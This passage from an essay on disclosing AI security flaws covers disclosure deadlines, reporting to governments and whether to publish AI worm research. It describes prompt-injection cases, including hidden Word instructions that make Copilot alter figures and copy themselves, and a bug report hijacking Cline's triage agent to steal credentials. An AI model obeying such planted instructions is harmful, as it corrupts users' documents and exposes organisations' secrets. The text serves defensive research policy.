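Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but it alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and the promise does not mention account suspension. The policy lists adversarial testing of models among its exclusions. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks, but it is unclear whether its promise covers the testing needed to find them. A researcher planning such tests should ask Anthropic first and keep a written copy of the answer.

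A company cannot make promises on behalf of prosecutors. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used against Morris. The research must aim to avoid harm, and its results must serve mainly to improve security or safety. The policy does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. It was written for security flaws, so it is less clear whether it covers a jailbreak that only produces harmful text.

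In the European Union, the main reporting duties fall on companies. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A laboratory demonstration does not trigger this duty. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. FLARE-AI does not prepare filings for regulators, so a company cannot assume that a report sent through it meets these duties.

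If a model produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending them may be a crime even for someone reporting the flaw. FLARE-AI directs such cases to the appropriate authorities and does not accept them itself.

### Whom to tell when there is no vendor

Guan and colleagues in Toronto had no company to notify, so they notified Canadian government bodies before publishing. They also invited other governments to contact them.

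Telling the government was a sensible start, since a national agency can warn hospitals, utilities and other operators that the researchers could not reach individually. The invitation to other countries was less useful as a warning because it appeared in the public paper, so governments that had not heard privately learned of the worm at the same time as everyone else. A worm would not stay within Canada, so it would be better to ask the first agency notified to alert its counterparts abroad before publication.

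Nicolas Papernot, one of the worm's creators, said it was well understood that others were pursuing similar work behind closed doors (University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*). If so, early warning was more useful than secrecy, provided it reached people who could act on it.

Different recipients can do different things with a warning:

| Recipient | What it could do | What it needs to know |
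|---|---|---|
| National cybersecurity agency | Warn essential services and foreign counterparts | How capable the attack is, what limits it, and when the paper will appear |
| CERT/CC or a similar coordinator | Find affected companies the researchers have missed | Which products and common weaknesses the attack exploited |
| Security companies | Build and test ways to detect the attack | What the attack looks like on a network or an infected machine |
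| The model's developer and the sites that host it | Test later models for the same ability | Which model the researchers used, and how much their own tools contributed |

All of these recipients can start work without the worm's source code. A security company could start from a description of how the worm behaves, such as office computers suddenly sending hundreds of questions to a language model on another machine in the same building. Leaving out the code also limits the damage if the report leaks.

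Reporting to a government agency needs some extra thought, because some agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, attack computers as well as defend them. A researcher can ask to deal with the defensive side and can leave out anything that would mainly help an attacker, but cannot control what the agency does with the report.

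## Setting the date of publication

A disclosure deadline gives the vendor time to write a fix and a reason to finish it. Publishing too early teaches attackers a method that still works, while waiting too long lets anyone who finds the flaw independently use it against people who have had no warning. Many researchers long treated 90 days as the default, but in November 2026 Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both decided it was too long.

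### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade before the team was formed. According to Google Project Zero, many fixes took more than six months and some never arrived, so the team adopted a fixed deadline of 90 days. Google (2015) called this deadline "middle-of-the-road" when it extended it to the rest of the company. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allowed 120.

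From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed its "90+30" policy. A vendor had 90 days to release a fix. If it did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing, to give users time to install the fix. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published on day 90, unless the vendor had promised a fix within a 14-day grace period. The team extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. For example, it gave processor makers 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in chip design.

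Project Zero's published figures run from 13 February 2015 to 29 July 2025. In that time vendors fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and 238 in the grace period, and left 60 unfixed when the deadline passed:

(1,629 + 238) ÷ (1,629 + 238 + 60) = 1,867 ÷ 1,927 = 96.9%

The team describes this as the share of flaws fixed by the deadline, but only 84.5% were fixed within the original 90 days. The figures also leave out flaws that vendors declined to fix.

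This record suggests that deadlines work but doesn't prove it, because Project Zero mostly compares vendors with their own past performance. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, for example, but it may have improved for other reasons. Some vendors also put Project Zero's reports ahead of reports that had no deadline. A researcher without Google's reputation may have to wait longer for a fix.

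#### Announcing reports early

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

Project Zero's Tim Willis said the trial targeted a delay between companies. A chip maker may fix its driver quickly, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker puts the fix into an update. The phone maker learns from an early announcement that a fix is coming and that it should ask about it.

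In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the idea. Willis argued that it would not help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software contains flaws. That argument is weaker now than in 2025, because an attacker who learns which image library has an unfixed flaw can use a language model to search the library for it.

#### Newer figures

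Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, which has more recent data from the trial, lists 107 reports from 2026 as of 3 November. Vendors had closed 57 of them, 44 were still open and within the deadline, and six had passed the deadline without a fix.

The 44 open reports were still within their 90 days, so it is fairer to look only at the 46 reports that Project Zero sent by 5 August.

| Outcome | February 2015 to July 2025 | Reports sent from January to 5 August 2026 |
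|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 (85%) | 37 (80%) |
| Fixed in the next 14 days | 238 (12%) | 3 (7%) |
| Not fixed by the deadline | 60 (3%) | 6 (13%) |

Vendors seem to have done somewhat worse in 2026, but the numbers are small and one of the six late flaws was only two days past its deadline. The 2026 list also counts a report as closed if the vendor decides not to fix the flaw, so the real rate could be a little lower. Five of the six late flaws were in Google's own Android system or Pixel phones. The two oldest had gone unfixed for 231 days.

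The list has less information about the delay the trial was meant to shorten. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, Project Zero did not know when the fix first reached a user's device.

#### Publishing without a fix

Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little short-term harm. An attacker usually needs several flaws to break into a modern device, and each report describes only one. Anyone skilled enough to find the others and combine them could probably have managed without the report.

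Many attacks on AI systems lack this protection. A prompt injection is ordinary text, and someone who has the exact wording may be able to use it without further work. A researcher who publishes one before the vulnerability is fixed therefore can't rely on Project Zero's experience unless the publication omits the wording.

### The Copilot for Word timeline

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot change the figures in a new document and copy the instructions into it. He published the finding in July 2026, in the third part of a series called *Context Collapse*, along with a timeline of his dealings with Microsoft.

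| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0 | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | 25 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| 3 April | 28 | Microsoft releases a new editing feature that blocks the original wording; Måløy gets a reworded version to work the same week, and Microsoft opens a second case |
| 4 June | 90 | The usual deadline passes |
| 8 June | 94 | Microsoft asks for a delay |
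| 14 July | 130 | Microsoft moves Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | 131 | Måløy gets a modified version to work on GPT-5.6, a still newer model |
| 28 July | 144 | Måløy publishes, with variants of the attack still working |

After the second fix failed, Måløy offered Microsoft two more weeks, according to Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*.

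Microsoft said it had addressed the findings. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reported that the company also described a strategy of blocking malicious instructions "at multiple points". Måløy agreed that Microsoft had blocked the prompts he originally sent. But in a passage that jmason quoted in *AI Worming through Word*, he pointed out that his report had also described the broader weakness, and that new wording still exploited it. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft was referring to the reported prompts, while Måløy meant any way of carrying out the attack.

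#### What more waiting would have achieved

Microsoft used the first 90 days to confirm the attack and block its original wording. It upgraded the model during the extra 54 days, but the upgrade stopped the attack for only one day. Måløy could not have known that in advance, and it was reasonable to wait for a specific change that might have worked.

By 15 July he had better evidence. Two fixes had failed against small changes in wording, so another fix of the same kind would probably have failed too. Waiting longer made sense only if Microsoft was about to limit what Copilot could do with text from a document, regardless of how an attacker worded that text. Telepolis reported that another fix was in preparation, but not what it would change.

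Meanwhile, customers knew nothing about the problem. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) found no CVE number and no separate Microsoft advisory for the flaw. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Måløy reasoned that a public warning would let organisations take precautions, while silence would leave them just as exposed. Staff could, for example, check outside documents before giving them to Copilot and review what it wrote.

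These precautions are tiresome and incomplete, and some offices will ignore them. Attackers also learned from the publication that the method worked, and a skilled one could write new wording from Måløy's description. Two more weeks was still a sensible limit. It gave Microsoft a last chance to finish something, and because there was no specific fix to wait for, a longer delay would mainly have kept customers uninformed.

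Måløy's other reports that year led to firmer fixes. He found that a malicious web page could plant an unwanted memory in Copilot, and Microsoft repaired that flaw for every customer without requiring them to act. He also found ways for outside emails to manipulate Copilot in Outlook, but the fix works only if the customer has turned on a setting that marks external senders. When a fix depends on customers changing a setting, they need to hear about the flaw before the fix can protect them.

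### The case for shorter deadlines

In May 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand argued that AI had made the 90-day deadline obsolete. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarised his case. Anand said the deadline was based on the assumptions that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, that any other finders will be slow, that the vendor has a head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack.

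Anand gave examples against each assumption. When he reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online shop for free, he learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. In a separate test, he compared the code of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, before and after it received security patches. With a language model's help, he built a working attack in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced specialists days.

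He also cited Dirty Frag, a flaw in Linux. Its finder had agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. Other people found and published the same kind of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

These three striking cases don't show how often rediscovery happens. Google's *Expanding Transparency* gives broader evidence, reporting that the company's reward programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. But people also send far more reports now, and Google does not give the total, so the chance that a second person will find any given flaw may have risen by much less than a factor of 15.

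Anand's examples support two separate changes. If other people are likely to find a flaw before the patch comes out, vendors should get less time to write it. If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, researchers have less reason to withhold details after its release.

The second argument matters less for hosted AI services. When Microsoft changes Copilot on its own servers, attackers don't receive a patch to examine. For open-source agents such as OpenClaw, attackers can compare the old and new code just as Anand did with React.

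#### What Project Zero changed

Project Zero accepted both arguments on 13 November 2026. Under its new policy, "Full X", it publishes every flaw X days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. It no longer allows the grace period or the extra 30 days. X is now 90, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

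| When the vendor releases a fix | Published under 90+30 | Published under Full 90 | Published under Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 80 | Day 110 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 100, promised in advance | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |

The first stage delays publication for vendors who release a fix quickly. Only vendors who take more than 60 days to release a fix lose time under Full 90.

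The final stage is much stricter. Of the 46 reports from 2026 whose 90 days had run out, vendors fixed only 15 within 30 days. Under Full 30, Project Zero would have published the other 31 without a fix. Vendors were working to a 90-day deadline and could probably have fixed some of those 31 sooner, but they will have to get much faster by 2028.

Project Zero also made the change because it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each flaw counts as fixed. It now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

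#### What Anthropic changed

Three days later, Anthropic announced new deadlines for publishing the flaws it finds in other people's software. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45. The previous deadline was 90 days for all flaws. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about severity. Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* noted. That may be right, but severity does affect how much harm attackers can do once they find the flaw. Publishing a severe flaw before it is fixed therefore risks more harm too, so severity is a better reason for a vendor to hurry than for a researcher to publish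 early.

Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about when to publish technical details after a patch. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before giving full details, so that people have time to install the fix. Project Zero now assumes that attackers can build an exploit as soon as a patch appears, and thinks a delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's delay may still protect people from less capable attackers, who would need the details to build an exploit.

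These rules cover reports that Anthropic sends. Someone who reports a jailbreak of Claude cannot hold Anthropic to the same 30 days.

### The case for giving maintainers more time

Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate switch to a short deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that the switch could pressure them to fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws, or lead some vendors to stop trying. Project Zero phased in the change partly in response.

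Critics were more worried about the people who maintain open-source software, many of them volunteers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Walton's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) quotes an April message in which the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. Stanley added that maintainers were also using these tools to write fixes.

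Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every flaw the team reported in 2026, except for one that took 31. The team's public list fits her account. The ten flaws listed for the Linux kernel and two smaller open-source projects, FreeType and libheif, took an average of 13 days to fix, compared with 73 days for Samsung's ten.

A short deadline may be harder for large companies with slow release schedules than for volunteers. But Project Zero sends a few carefully prepared reports, and companies pay many of the people who work on Linux. A small project that receives dozens of reports at once could struggle even if it could fix any one of them within a week.

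#### Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports (71%), and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (about 12%).

Overload doesn't explain the whole gap. Outside security firms had checked only 1,862 of the reported flaws. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, and some of those may be false alarms. But even if all 629 patches were for checked reports, maintainers would have patched only 34% of those.

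A few of the patches may not have resulted from Anthropic's work. The security company VulnCheck found several that seem to have come out before Anthropic sent its report. Maintainers may have found those flaws themselves or heard about them from someone else, which would support Anand's argument about rediscovery.

Anthropic's 12% and Project Zero's 96.9% are calculated differently, so the gap doesn't mean that open-source maintainers are eight times worse at fixing flaws. Project Zero counts only flaws that vendors either fixed or left unfixed past the deadline. Anthropic divides known patches by every report it has sent, including those sent a few days before the count. Anthropic also counts real flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, which Project Zero leaves out.

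The method makes a large difference. Project Zero's 2026 rate is 87% when calculated from the 46 reports that had reached their deadline, but it would be 53% if calculated Anthropic's way, by dividing the 57 closed reports by all 107. A fair comparison would need the share of Anthropic's checked reports that maintainers patched within 90 days, which the headline counts do not include.

Anthropic's unpublished reports are better evidence that maintainers are overloaded. Anthropic has not published some critical and high-severity flaws that have passed the old 90-day deadline, and is giving their maintainers 30 more days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic is also short of capacity. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, more than three times as many as Anthropic had reported through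 those firms.

The number of known flaws will probably keep growing. Organisations with early access to Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity models found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

Both sides of the dispute are partly right. Secrecy is less reliable than it was, so a long delay before publication protects users less. But publishing sooner does not increase the number of people available to write patches. Researchers can help by suggesting a fix with each report, as Anthropic does where it can.

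### Choosing a date

The first report to the vendor should give the planned publication date and the conditions that would change it. The vendor can then plan around the date, and the two sides don't have to argue about it for the first time the day before publication.

The publication date should be earlier if attackers are already using the flaw or if other people have found it. Anthropic and Google both work to a seven-day deadline when attackers are already using a flaw. A flaw that other people have found is unlikely to stay secret, so researchers may want to ask the vendor how many similar reports it has received.

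#### When a full fix is possible

For a bug in one product, 90 days is now better treated as a maximum than as a default. For a hosted AI service, where users have nothing to install, 30 to 45 days is a reasonable first proposal. Software that other companies have to pass on to users may need longer.

An extension should be short and tied to the patch's release date. Two weeks is sensible if the vendor has already scheduled the patch, but an open-ended promise to keep working on the problem is not a good reason to wait.

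The researcher should test the fix before publishing. If an attack used to work 20% of the time, the test needs 14 failures in a row to bring the chance of seeing that streak without a working fix below 5%. Some of the tests should also use new wording, because a fix that blocks only the original prompt is incomplete.

The researcher can publish soon after the fix proves effective if the vendor has applied it for everyone. If users have to install it themselves, they can first get a brief notice to do so immediately, and the full details can follow about 30 days later.

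#### When only a partial fix is possible

For a weakness like the one in Copilot for Word, the publication date should depend on a specific mitigation. Before agreeing to a delay, the researcher can ask the vendor what will change by the end of it. A delay is worthwhile if the vendor will stop Copilot from sending data to outside servers. If the vendor plans to train the model to resist the attack, one extension may be worthwhile, but the Copilot case suggests that a second is hard to justify if rewording the attack quickly defeats the first round of training.

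The publication should say which versions of the attack the vendor has blocked, which still work, and what users can do in the meantime. If several developers are affected, they should all have the same date, counted from the day the last of them received a usable report. The researcher also needs a final date that applies to everyone, so that one slow company can't delay publication indefinitely.

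#### When no fix is possible

For a capability such as the Toronto worm's, the only reason to delay publication is to let defenders prepare. If the team has decided to publish, it can ask each organisation it warns what preparations that organisation will make and how long they will take. For example, a security company might need three weeks to test its detection software, and a national agency might need two weeks to warn hospitals.

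The team can publish when the longest of these tasks is finished, or when a time limit it announced at the start runs out, whichever comes first. CERT/CC's 45 days is a reasonable limit because it gives organisations time to prepare without letting them postpone publication indefinitely.

#### When a conference deadline presses

Submitting a paper does not make it public, so a researcher can report a flaw and submit the paper in the same week. The date that matters is when outsiders can first learn the details, whether from a preprint, the published conference paper, or a talk.

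The simplest way to decide when to report a flaw to the vendor is to count back from the publication date. If a paper will appear on 1 August and the vendor should have 90 days, the vendor has to receive the report by 3 May. A team that wants to post a preprint in June would have to report by early March. Even a list of accepted papers can reveal too much if a title names the product and the type of attack.

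A researcher who reports an attack to the vendor late should delay the preprint or leave out the details that make the attack usable, because the vendor should not lose time to a conference schedule it did not choose. A vendor that has had its full 90 days should not expect the researcher to postpone publication.

The vendor may also publish first. Google will automatically release reports submitted to its main reward programme from 1 December 2026 if they earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. The researcher can propose edits but should check the rules before submitting, particularly if a paper on the same flaw is still under review.

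## Deciding whether to publish a worm demonstration

Researchers who find an ordinary flaw can safely assume they will publish it and need only decide when, because the description loses most of its value to attackers once the vendor repairs the product. A worm demonstration can stay useful to attackers for years, so its builders also have to decide whether to publish it at all. They can publish everything, publish the evidence but withhold what others would need to reproduce the attack, or publish nothing.

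### Publishing everything

Supporters of open publication think defenders need the whole attack, including the code. With the code, a security company can run the worm against its own detection software instead of guessing from a description how the worm behaves. Open publication also lets other scientists check the result. The Toronto team, for example, did not name its language model, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the worm's success came from the model rather than the tools around it.

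These supporters also doubt that secrecy keeps much from attackers. Mike Wilkes, the security chief at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that if a defender has had an idea, it is safe to presume that an attacker is working on it too. HotHardware similarly wrote in *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* that a determined attacker with a suitable model and hardware could recreate the Toronto paper's worm without the missing details. If so, leaving them out mostly hampers honest researchers.

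The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, explained that openness improves security when secrets are hard to keep and outsiders can help. Flaws in open-source software are hard to hide, and outside programmers improve the code once they know about them. An army gains nothing by publishing the location of its land mines, because outsiders have little to teach it. A worm demonstration falls between these cases, because outsiders could help design defences, but a team can keep its own code secret far more easily than a flaw in public code.

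In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the full source code and transcripts of its experiments with self-replicating AI agents.

### Publishing the evidence and withholding the means

The Toronto researchers published their results but left out details that would help someone build the worm. In their public Q&A, Guan and colleagues wrote that "not disclosing these findings would be unethical", because criminals and state hackers are probably doing similar work and the whole security community needs to develop countermeasures. Their colleague Nicolas Papernot called sharing the findings the first step towards getting researchers, industry and policymakers to act, according to Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet*.

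They also published because public debate about AI and hacking had concentrated on the largest models, and earlier evaluators had dismissed small downloadable models as too weak to be a serious threat. A government that believed them might restrict access to large models and think it had dealt with the problem. Private warnings to a few Canadian agencies would not have corrected that belief elsewhere.

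Publishing a worm demonstration while leaving out details makes sense only if attackers differ in skill. If criminals can already build such worms, leaving out details protects nobody, and if they can't, they learn from the paper that it is possible. A state agency might be able to build an AI worm without help, so the public needs a warning. A small criminal group might not be able to, so withholding the details could still stop it.

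### Not publishing, or not building

Opponents of publication think the most useful fact for an attacker is that the attack works. Before June 2026, a criminal who considered building an AI-driven worm risked spending months on something that would fail. Afterwards, the criminal knew that a small model from 2025 would suffice if the tools around it were good. The Toronto team could not have redacted that fact, since it was the paper's main finding. A team that holds back a paper can also still publish it later, but it can't undo publication.

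Some people who write about AI safety compare such work to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a virus or other organism a new ability, such as spreading more easily, to study it. They object to making a danger worse to learn how to defend against it when nobody has a good defence yet. They would worry less about publication if defenders could respond quickly and reliably. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has argued for years against creating new strains of flu that could cause a pandemic. He thinks safer experiments can answer many of the same questions, and that one laboratory accident could kill a huge number of people.

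Few people have made this argument against the worm papers specifically. The nearest thing to it is a mild remark in a Czech commentary, Lidovky.cz's *Virus, který přemýšlí* (2026), that the Toronto paper, even with its omissions, contained enough to interest people who might want to use it. But the commentator also thought that attackers had surely had the same idea already, so the remark was hardly a call not to publish. Among scholars, Shevlane and Dafoe come closest. In 2020, before any of the worms existed, they tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

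The shortage of named critics is only weak evidence that they are wrong, because anyone who thinks attention helps attackers has a reason not to write about the subject, and a team that decides not to build a worm has nothing to publish.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's theory

Shevlane and Dafoe try to work out whether a publication will help attackers or defenders more. They start with what attackers would have learned anyway, which they call counterfactual possession. The more likely attackers are to make the same discovery themselves or hear about it from other attackers, the less harm publication does.

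Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument that a team may as well publish because another research group soon will. If every group reasons this way, they all publish, and each can blame the others. In their view, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The next factor is whether attackers can use the research, which means finding it, understanding it and having whatever else the attack requires. Defensive research can help them too. The researchers who built Grover, a fake-news generator, used a detector to filter its articles, and the ones that got through were harder to detect than unfiltered ones. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

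Publication matters most for people who are skilled enough to use the research but not to have done it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would like to release an AI-driven worm. Ten could build one unaided, 90 could build one with a paper's help, and 900 could not manage even then. Publishing the paper raises the number of capable attackers from 10 to 100. If the team also releases its code, and 500 of the remaining 900 can run it, the number rises to 600. AI coding agents have probably widened the zone since 2020, because someone who can't write such software can now ask an agent to try.

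Under the theory, how much publication helps defenders depends on the same two factors, what they would have known anyway and whether they can use the research. It also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate the last two points with door locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which are useful, and that would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

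The theory covers only the effects on security. Publication can have other benefits, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, and Shevlane and Dafoe say these need weighing separately. They do not say how much each factor should count, so two people could assess every factor the same way and still disagree about whether to publish.

### Applying the theory to the two kinds of worm

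The theory gives different answers for a prompt worm and an AI-driven worm.

| Question | Prompt worm | AI-driven worm |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have worked it out anyway? | Probably, since prompt injection is well known and experiments are cheap | Many would have had the idea, but few could have built a working version |
| Could they use the publication? | Easily, if it includes wording that still works | With difficulty, unless it includes the code |
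| Would defenders have known anyway? | Developers knew about prompt injection, but many had not seen it spread | Administrators knew they should patch; many experts thought small models were too weak |
| Does a good defence exist? | For some systems, such as sandboxing for OpenClaw | No single defence, but patching and dividing networks would slow the worm |
| Who has to adopt it? | One company for a hosted product; each owner for a self-hosted agent | Every organisation with a network |

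The most dangerous part of a publication on a prompt worm is usually a short piece of text that a person with little skill can copy. That text may quickly become less useful to attackers when a developer changes the model or blocks the wording. The general method is less sensitive, because an attacker can install an open-source agent and experiment in private. Developers can also act on a description of the method, and OpenClaw's owners can turn on the sandbox setting that stopped AgentWorm. There is therefore a strong case for publishing the method and the defence together once the affected developers have had time to respond.

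The dangerous part of an AI-driven worm is the engineering. A criminal working from the redacted Toronto paper would have to build tools like the team's. Releasing the code would remove that obstacle for many people. The code would also stay useful for longer than a prompt, because no company can block it and attackers could switch to better models as they came out.

Defenders would gain less from the code than attackers would. The main defences, such as installing patches and dividing networks, are decades old, and administrators can apply them without the worm. Security companies could test their detection software on it, but there are few enough of them that a research team could share it with them individually. The theory therefore supports publishing the Toronto results in some form only if the alarm itself is useful, which it might be if it prompts people who ignored the old advice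 to follow it.

Researchers can increase the benefit of publishing relative to the risk by including something that mainly helps defenders. The Morris II study included a detector. Guan and colleagues promised to release their simulated company network so that others can test defences without having the worm. Attackers could also practise on the network, but they can set up a few vulnerable machines themselves without much trouble.

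### Evidence from ordinary software flaws

The two sides predict different effects from disclosure, and researchers have tested some of these predictions on ordinary software. The evidence suggests that disclosure gives attackers ideas, but that the harm depends heavily on whether a fix is ready.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reviews a study in which Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. That figure is a maximum, not an average, and attackers had already shown that these 18 flaws were worth using. But the attacks had also gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so the lack of disclosure had not protected the early victims.

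*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* is closer to the question a research team faces, because it compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change, so attackers apparently acted sooner rather than more often. Earlier attacks are still bad for organisations that need weeks to install a patch.

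In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that attacks jumped when a vendor released a patch for a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. Patches for flaws that were already known reduced attacks. The jump fits Himanshu Anand's observation that a patch can show an attacker where to look.

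Disclosure also makes vendors release patches faster. In a later study, Arora, Telang and two other colleagues estimated that disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This supports the old argument for full disclosure, although a patch protects only the people who install it.

A recent natural experiment is more reassuring. In April 2026 Anthropic gave large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's rules barred Chinese firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the two groups and found that the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms.

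The number of flaws under attack did not rise with the number of disclosures, though it should have if disclosure mainly helped attackers. Before the programme, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the US firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. If a firm's disclosures rose from 100 to 250 while the share exploited fell from 1.4% to 0.5%, for example, the expected number of exploited flaws would barely change, going from 1.4 to 1.25. Most of the fall was in the share of flaws that attackers were already using when the firms disclosed them, which suggests that the firms were finding flaws before attackers did.

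The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms and China has different disclosure rules. Mosk could also see when vendors fixed flaws, but not when customers installed the fixes. And the firms were announcing flaws in their own products, not publishing working attacks on other people's. The result is good evidence for finding, fixing and disclosing flaws, but it is little help in deciding whether to publish a worm.

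Most of these studies are limited to software flaws, which vendors usually have a fix for before the public hears of them. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with a retrievable patch on GitHub and found that developers had written the fix before disclosure in 97.1% of cases, by a median of 18 days. No comparable fix exists for an AI-driven worm, so the studies' reassuring results may not apply to worms.

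The underlying data are also poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of real attacks and could date a patch for only 15.7% of them. Many of the recorded attack dates were just the dates when someone added the flaw to a catalogue. In their first measurement, 40% of the attack dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code, so a researcher who didn't check them would have concluded that attacks begin as soon as the code is published.

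### Would attackers have found the worms anyway?

Several teams built AI worms within a short time. Morris II appeared in 2024, and AgentWorm, Måløy's Copilot attack, the cross-platform worm and the Toronto worm followed in 2026. Anthropic published its replication experiments in October 2026. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, called Anthropic's findings unsurprising and in line with other recent work, according to Daily Dispatch's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets*.

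This shows that many skilled people could have come up with the ideas. It is weaker evidence that attackers would have thought of them without publication, because the researchers read one another's papers. Guan and colleagues, for example, cite the earlier email worm. Later teams may have been quicker because they knew that something similar had worked, and opponents of publication fear that attackers will learn the same thing.

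The Toronto team used a complete model on one powerful chip, while Anthropic split a model across 15 smart televisions. The teams arrived at the same general idea independently, but that does not mean any of them could have reproduced another's engineering. Rediscovery is therefore a good argument for disclosing that AI-driven worms exist, but a much weaker one for publishing their code.

### The attack on Cline

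Nobody has publicly traced an attack to one of the worm papers, but in early 2026 an attacker copied a researcher's demonstration of an attack on an AI agent.

Cline is an AI coding assistant with more than five million installations, according to its developers. In December 2025 they set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a stranger could hijack the agent through a bug report and eventually steal the credentials that Cline used to release its software. Khan reported this privately on 1 January and followed up three times, but got no useful reply. He published on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes.

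Michael Bargury (2026) established in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that an unknown person had used the attack on the real project on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article. Khan had tested his method on a public copy of the project, and the attacker's text closely matched his. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably watching Khan's public activity. Khan also saw signs that the attacker had used an attack tool Khan had released earlier.

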